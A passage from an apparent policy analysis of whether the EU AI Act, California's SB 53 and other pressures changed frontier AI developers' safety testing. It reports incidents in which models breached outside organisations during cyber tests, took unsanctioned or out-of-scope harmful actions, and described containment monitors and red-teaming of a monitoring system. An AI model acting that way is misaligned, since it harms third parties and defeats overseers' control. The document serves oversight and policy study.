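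The Future of Life Institute's experts credited Meta with strong threat modelling and more internal and external testing, but gave it a D+ for Risk Assessment. They criticised Meta for, among other things, leaving out manipulation, not disclosing its thresholds, and having a framework that gave the board no power over deployment decisions.

Several explanations are possible. SB 53 took effect about three months before the release, and the risks in Meta's report (weapons, cyberattack and loss of control) match California's list fairly well. Meta's 2025 framework had omitted loss of control. The report adds it but leaves out manipulation, which only the Code covers. This suggests that SB 53 influenced the report more than the Code did, but the evidence is weak because Meta's main competitors already tested for loss of control and Meta may just have been catching up.

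The statute also explains why there is a report better than it explains the report's depth, since a few pages of summaries would have been enough. The experts noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a reshuffle of its leadership, which would explain the extra effort. The model's test results would also explain it, because a company whose tests put a model in its own high-risk category has to explain why it released the model anyway. Llama 4 and Muse Spark differ in the law that applied, the people in charge and what the model could do, and evidence from a single company can't separate the effects of the three.

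Part of the increase in Meta's overall score is unrelated to testing. Its information-sharing grade rose from a D− to a D+, and one indicator in that category is whether a company answers the institute's survey, which Meta did in 2026 but not for the Winter edition.

### xAI's thin evaluations

xAI had made a public commitment to the safety chapter by the time it released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, yet the card it published was thin. For biology and chemistry, xAI used knowledge questions, a text-only version of a virology test, and tasks on laboratory protocols, scientific papers and genetic cloning. For cyberattack it used a set of questions and the hacking challenges in Cybench. It concluded that the model performed about as well on these as other frontier models, and well below human professionals on cyber tasks.

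The Grok 4.1 model card reports no tests of AI research ability and assigns the model no risk level, although xAI's safety framework contains numerical thresholds. The institute's experts found nothing in the framework linking a breached threshold to a release decision, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

However, the 0.52 drop in xAI's score is a poor measure of its testing, which was thin both before and after the duties began. Converted into numbers, its grades fell by 0.3 in risk assessment, 0.3 in safety frameworks, 1.0 in governance and 1.0 in information sharing, so the last two account for about three quarters of the 2.6 total. Under information sharing, for the first time since the index began, xAI did not return the survey.

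This supports the view that a duty without enforcement has little effect on a developer that doesn't want to comply. Grok 4.1 came out nine months before the Commission could impose a fine and about six weeks before SB 53 took effect. xAI might also argue that Grok 4.1 was an update of Grok 4 and shares its grace period until August 2027. The model card for a Grok model released after 2 August 2026 would be a better test.

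The case is just as much evidence against explanations based on voluntary commitments and pressure from competitors. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments and had its own safety framework, and its competitors were publishing much longer reports, yet its model card was not thorough. The Code's effect on xAI's confidential Model Report is unknown.

### Mistral in last place

Mistral signed the whole Code and came last, with a score of 0.33. The institute found no safety framework and no reported dangerous-capability tests for Mistral Large 3. The experts added that the company's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. Mistral did not answer the survey. Its transparency was already falling before the duties began. Its score on Stanford's scorecard dropped from 55 in 2024 to 18 in 2025, the second score being for Mistral Medium 3.

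The Code's Safety and Security chapter has consequences only for a company whose model poses systemic risk, and the Commission's list of signatories does not identify those companies. So the fact that Mistral has published no tests doesn't prove that signing the Code means nothing. If Mistral Large 3 doesn't pose systemic risk, Mistral has broken no promise by publishing no tests; if it does, Mistral owes the AI Office a confidential Model Report.

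The institute's choice of companies also affects the comparison. It aims to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia, and Mistral is the only European company. If the institute had chosen companies on capability alone, it might have left Mistral out, and then no signatory would have scored lower than xAI.

Model capability and legal coverage are therefore the most likely explanations. A company with a weaker model has less reason to run expensive tests for bioweapons or cyberattack capabilities, whatever commitments it has signed. Mistral is also less likely than the largest American developers to meet California's thresholds for compute and revenue.

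### A change that a regulator could trace

On 8 October 2026 the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, reported that ten developers had made, or committed to make, changes after its scrutiny: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Here, by contrast, Meta, which refused to sign the European Code, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, moved in the same direction as the Code's signatories.

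In December 2024, the ICO said it had found "a serious lack of transparency", especially about training data, and would turn its attention to organisations that weren't doing enough (Almond, 2024, *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*). In 2025 it set up a supervision programme for 11 developers, choosing them for their likelihood of non-compliance, UK market share and use of higher-risk training data.

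The standard was fairly precise. The changes concern duties that already existed, mainly in the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* points out. The law firm TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) sets out the weaknesses by legal provision. For example:

- Under the transparency rules, the ICO found vague statements, such as that training data "may incidentally include personal data". It also found privacy information scattered across several documents. Developers responded by publishing separate privacy notices about model training or rewriting the ones they had.
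- Under the rule that lets a company process personal data for its "legitimate interests", the ICO found too little evidence that the processing was necessary. Developers agreed to update their written assessments and provide evidence that their approaches to training work.

Here an outsider can see which legal duty applied, which companies were involved, what specific fault was found and how it was corrected. The ICO could see documents that the public couldn't, and it asked for changes one by one. It then published the result and said it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises. It also reported that it had paused its engagement with xAI because it had opened a formal investigation into Grok.

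The ICO is reporting on its own success, and its announcement doesn't separate changes already made from changes only promised, or list which company did what. Other regulators were also pressing the same firms. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, had confirmed that AI models can retain personal data from their training. Some developers might have rewritten their notices in response to European regulators rather than the ICO.

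Even so, the evidence is much stronger than any available on dangerous-capability testing. The European AI Office has held its own compliance dialogues with developers since August 2025, but they are confidential, so outsiders can't match the Office's questions to tests that developers later added. If the Office had told xAI that its evaluations left out AI research, published that finding, and later recorded that xAI had added RE-Bench, one line in xAI's next system card would be better evidence of the law's effect than all nine scores in the index.

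## Other causes of the same changes

Public criticism, stronger models, security incidents, the American government and commercial interests would have put pressure on developers even without AI laws. Of these, the security incidents of July 2026 have the best-documented effect on testing. Within six weeks of OpenAI's disclosure that its models had breached Hugging Face, Anthropic paused its outside cyber tests, wrote new rules for them and restarted them. It said the disclosure had prompted it to investigate.

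### Criticism and scorecards

If developers test to protect their reputations, they should act soon after criticism whether or not a law applies, and they should mostly change what outsiders can see. The missing system cards of 2025 only partly fit this explanation. Google published its short card for Gemini 2.5 Pro before the European duties began, so no law can have forced it to do so. But a company worried about its reputation had reason to act faster than Google and xAI did.

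Anthropic responded more quickly to METR, a critic it had invited. It gave METR an unredacted copy of its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February 2026, and by 3 March it had sent a revised document. METR (2026) expected the public version to change to match. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report from February more harshly. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, and that a staff survey the report cited was weak evidence because of its sample size and framing. Anthropic kept using METR as a reviewer, and METR has since reviewed the section on automated AI research in the August edition too. SB 53 doesn't require such reviews, so Anthropic's standing with researchers explains them better than the law does.

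Public scorecards have had less visible effect. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers and cited its o3 system card for their findings. The two institutes and Apollo also tested GPT-5.5 a year later. OpenAI was therefore already using outside testers before the European duties began, and the survey mostly collected what the company was willing to publish anyway.

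The pressure a scorecard puts on companies can also originate in a law. The institute counts signing the European Code as one of ten indicators in one of its six domains. If the experts weighted the indicators equally, signing would add at most 4.3 / (10 × 6), or about 0.07 points, which is too little to persuade a company to sign. But a company that did sign to improve its grade would be acting to protect its reputation, under a standard that exists only because of the AI Act. Similarly, SB 53 allowed the Midas Project to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, rather than just a promise, in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

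### Models that outgrow their tests

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96 percent of the hacking challenges in Anthropic's Cybench tests, so those tests can't show how much stronger the next model is.

Suppose a test has 40 tasks and testers run each one ten times, which makes 400 attempts. A new model that fails half as often as its predecessor should be easy to recognise, but that depends on where the scores lie:

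| | Old model | New model | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test | 50% | 75% | 25 points | 3.3 points |
| Saturated test | 96% | 98% | 2 points | 1.2 points |

On the hard test, the difference is more than seven times the standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. On the saturated test it is less than twice the standard error, and testers could not be confident that the new model was better at all. (The calculation treats the attempts as independent.)

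Saturation should therefore lead the companies with the strongest models to use new tests in the fields where those models have improved most, regardless of local law. The record on cyberattack testing matches this. The UK AI Security Institute built its Zero Energy network although no British law required it to, and Meta tested Muse Spark on long cyberattack scenarios without having signed the Code. Companies with weaker models published little or nothing.

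Harder tests do not necessarily give better predictions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make sure results are informative outside the test settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems become more complex, because each added part introduces more sources of variation.

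Saturation doesn't explain the manipulation tests, so the Code remains the better explanation for them. Google set a threshold for manipulation in September 2025, and its two most recent models had the same maximum effect on people's beliefs, so it had no saturated test to replace. For cyberattack, both the Code and saturation give developers a reason to replace old tests, since a signatory would struggle to call its methods state of the art if it relied on a test its model could almost completely solve.

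### The incidents of July 2026

An incident should prompt changes within weeks, at the companies involved and in whichever part of testing failed, while a law should prompt changes near its start date at every company it covers. For changes made in the summer of 2026, dates alone are not enough to tell which was the cause, because the AI Office's enforcement powers began three days after Anthropic disclosed its breaches.

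| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on cyber threats from frontier models |
| 12 June | A US directive suspends access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the breach of Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses breaches of three organisations |
| 2 August | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers |
| 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute reports an incident in its own tests |
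| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests, on the likeliest date |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces new rules for cyber evaluations |
| 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI pledge to embed outside evaluators |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that METR staff have moved in |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI, which announces four outside assessors |

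Anthropic's stated reasons are better evidence than the dates. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company attributes the changes to the incidents. It describes a failure of operational security and two faults in its models, which were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task and reasoned their way past signs that the systems they had reached were real. The main changes to testing were:

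- Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. Both had resumed by 31 August.
- New software monitors internal cyber tests as they run. If a model tries to leave the test environment, the software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.
- Anthropic asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. They include working without internet access by default, checking the test environment before every evaluation, confirming that each task can be solved, and telling the model which targets are in scope.

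SB 53 prescribes none of these steps, and one of the incidents came to light without it. Anthropic looked for breaches because a competitor had disclosed one. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts, but missed some transcripts in that search. While assembling material for METR in August, it found a fourth breach, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic (2026)). It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. SB 53 was already in force in January, but a duty to report incidents does little to uncover one that nobody has noticed.

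Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and it added evaluations for it. One is a hacking exercise that a model can complete only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of these simulated runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results carry over to the real world, because the models acted only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. Still, these evaluations have a clearer cause than any new test that can be traced to a law.

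OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter controls on its agents and faster intervention when they misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The company said the stricter standards took "substantial engineering work" and "meaningful compute", Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. OpenAI also gave outsiders more time. It first gave three researchers, two of them from METR, two days on site to investigate the breach, and they eventually had six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

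The British institute had a similar problem. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, reports that agents in the institute's cyber tests took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 percent) between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, which some realistic tests need. It contained the incident in about an hour and published a report a week later. Anthropic now works with testers who need such access on unreleased models to determine whether the testers can reliably stop a run that goes out of scope.

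For some weeks, the incidents reduced outside testing, which the Code is meant to encourage. They also shaped the regulator's questions. Wright reports that in August the AI Office asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind how they test for cyber risks and what they do when a model breaches containment. If developers now improve their containment further, the incidents and the law could both be part of the reason.

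### Pressure from Washington

The American government has influenced developers mainly through security powers and voluntary arrangements. The executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models before release, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). Wright puts the window at up to 30 days. Officials discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 4 August, but have kept the testing criteria private. The framework exempts models whose weights anyone can download.

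The suspension of Fable 5 was much harsher. The directive covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, and Anthropic disabled both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a possible jailbreak but disputed the basis for the order, saying that the technique had turned up minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could find. The government has not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind, and the Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

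The order probably gives developers a stronger incentive than the AI laws do. Anthropic lost up to 18 days of sales of its two strongest models, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A developer that wanted to avoid a similar order would test its safeguards more thoroughly and let American agencies test its models first. The White House reportedly asked that American authorities test before the British institute, which suggests that American agencies have started going first. The effect on the tests themselves is harder to see because neither the order nor the criteria are public, so outsiders can't tell what result would have satisfied the government.

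### The embedded-evaluator pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge that day, the fastest response by one developer to another in this record. The White House accord, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", came 17 days later, so it cannot have prompted the pledges.

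Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, described in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, is closer to what Anthropic pledged. The table compares the METR arrangement with OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, whose terms appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and, at more length, in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

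| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk staff, apart from customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Company's control over publication | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance | May redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
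| Evaluator's right to object | May say publicly that redactions are excessive | May explain how redactions and other limits affect its conclusions |

OpenAI's other agreements are narrower. Transluce has about six weeks and may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would cover less than METR had proposed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. OpenAI's announcement cited the White House accord but did not mention Altman's pledge, and thezvi reads this as a retreat. The accord is less demanding than the pledge, since a company can satisfy it with any independent auditor or evaluator.

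Pending regulation might have prompted the pledges. Illinois legislators had passed a law requiring annual audits, and less than three weeks before Amodei's essay, the AI Office had asked developers how much access they give external evaluators. But the evaluators' tasks don't resemble the coming legal duties. An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer followed its own framework, and thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments does that. The assessments examine whether models misbehave and whether anyone would notice, which are the questions the July incidents raised.

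Outsiders had also begun this work earlier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot, begun in February 2026, on the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. SB 53's duty to report on internal use had taken effect a few weeks earlier and may have helped, but the law didn't require an outside assessor.

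The absence of regulation may have mattered more. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that evaluators have "taken on outsized importance" without a federal push for rules. It also links Amodei's essay to the departure of researchers who had warned about the technology. Companies could also have hoped that visibly policing themselves would head off stricter laws. If so, the threat of regulation would be a cause, even though the pledges look nothing like the regulation.

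The pledges depend on employees being willing to talk to the evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three staff members, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

### Customers, investors and lawsuits

Commercial interest is the hardest cause to test because it can favour both more and less evaluation. Business customers and investors want assurance that a model won't break into someone else's network, but they also want the next model soon. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing stock-market listings in August, according to Wright, and a serious incident just before a listing would be expensive. That could explain some of the money spent on containment. It doesn't explain the timing very well, since Anthropic had started a company-wide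 security effort in April, before any of the breaches came to light. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Anthropic said it did this because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

Lawsuits have a more visible link to testing. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach, which he called one of 80 known incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports claims of public nuisance and breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. It announced its four outside assessors the same day, but it had said in October that it was finalising the contracts, so the suit can at most have influenced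 the timing of the announcement.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated 20 concessions from OpenAI when they allowed it to restructure, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires the new corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in decisions about safety and security, regardless of the company's safety framework.

In the new suit, Bonta argues that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. A developer's published commitments can therefore expose it to a lawsuit even where SB 53 does not apply, which gives its lawyers another reason to keep those commitments vague. Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he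 succeeds, a court could tell OpenAI how to contain a model during a test, which SB 53 leaves to the company.
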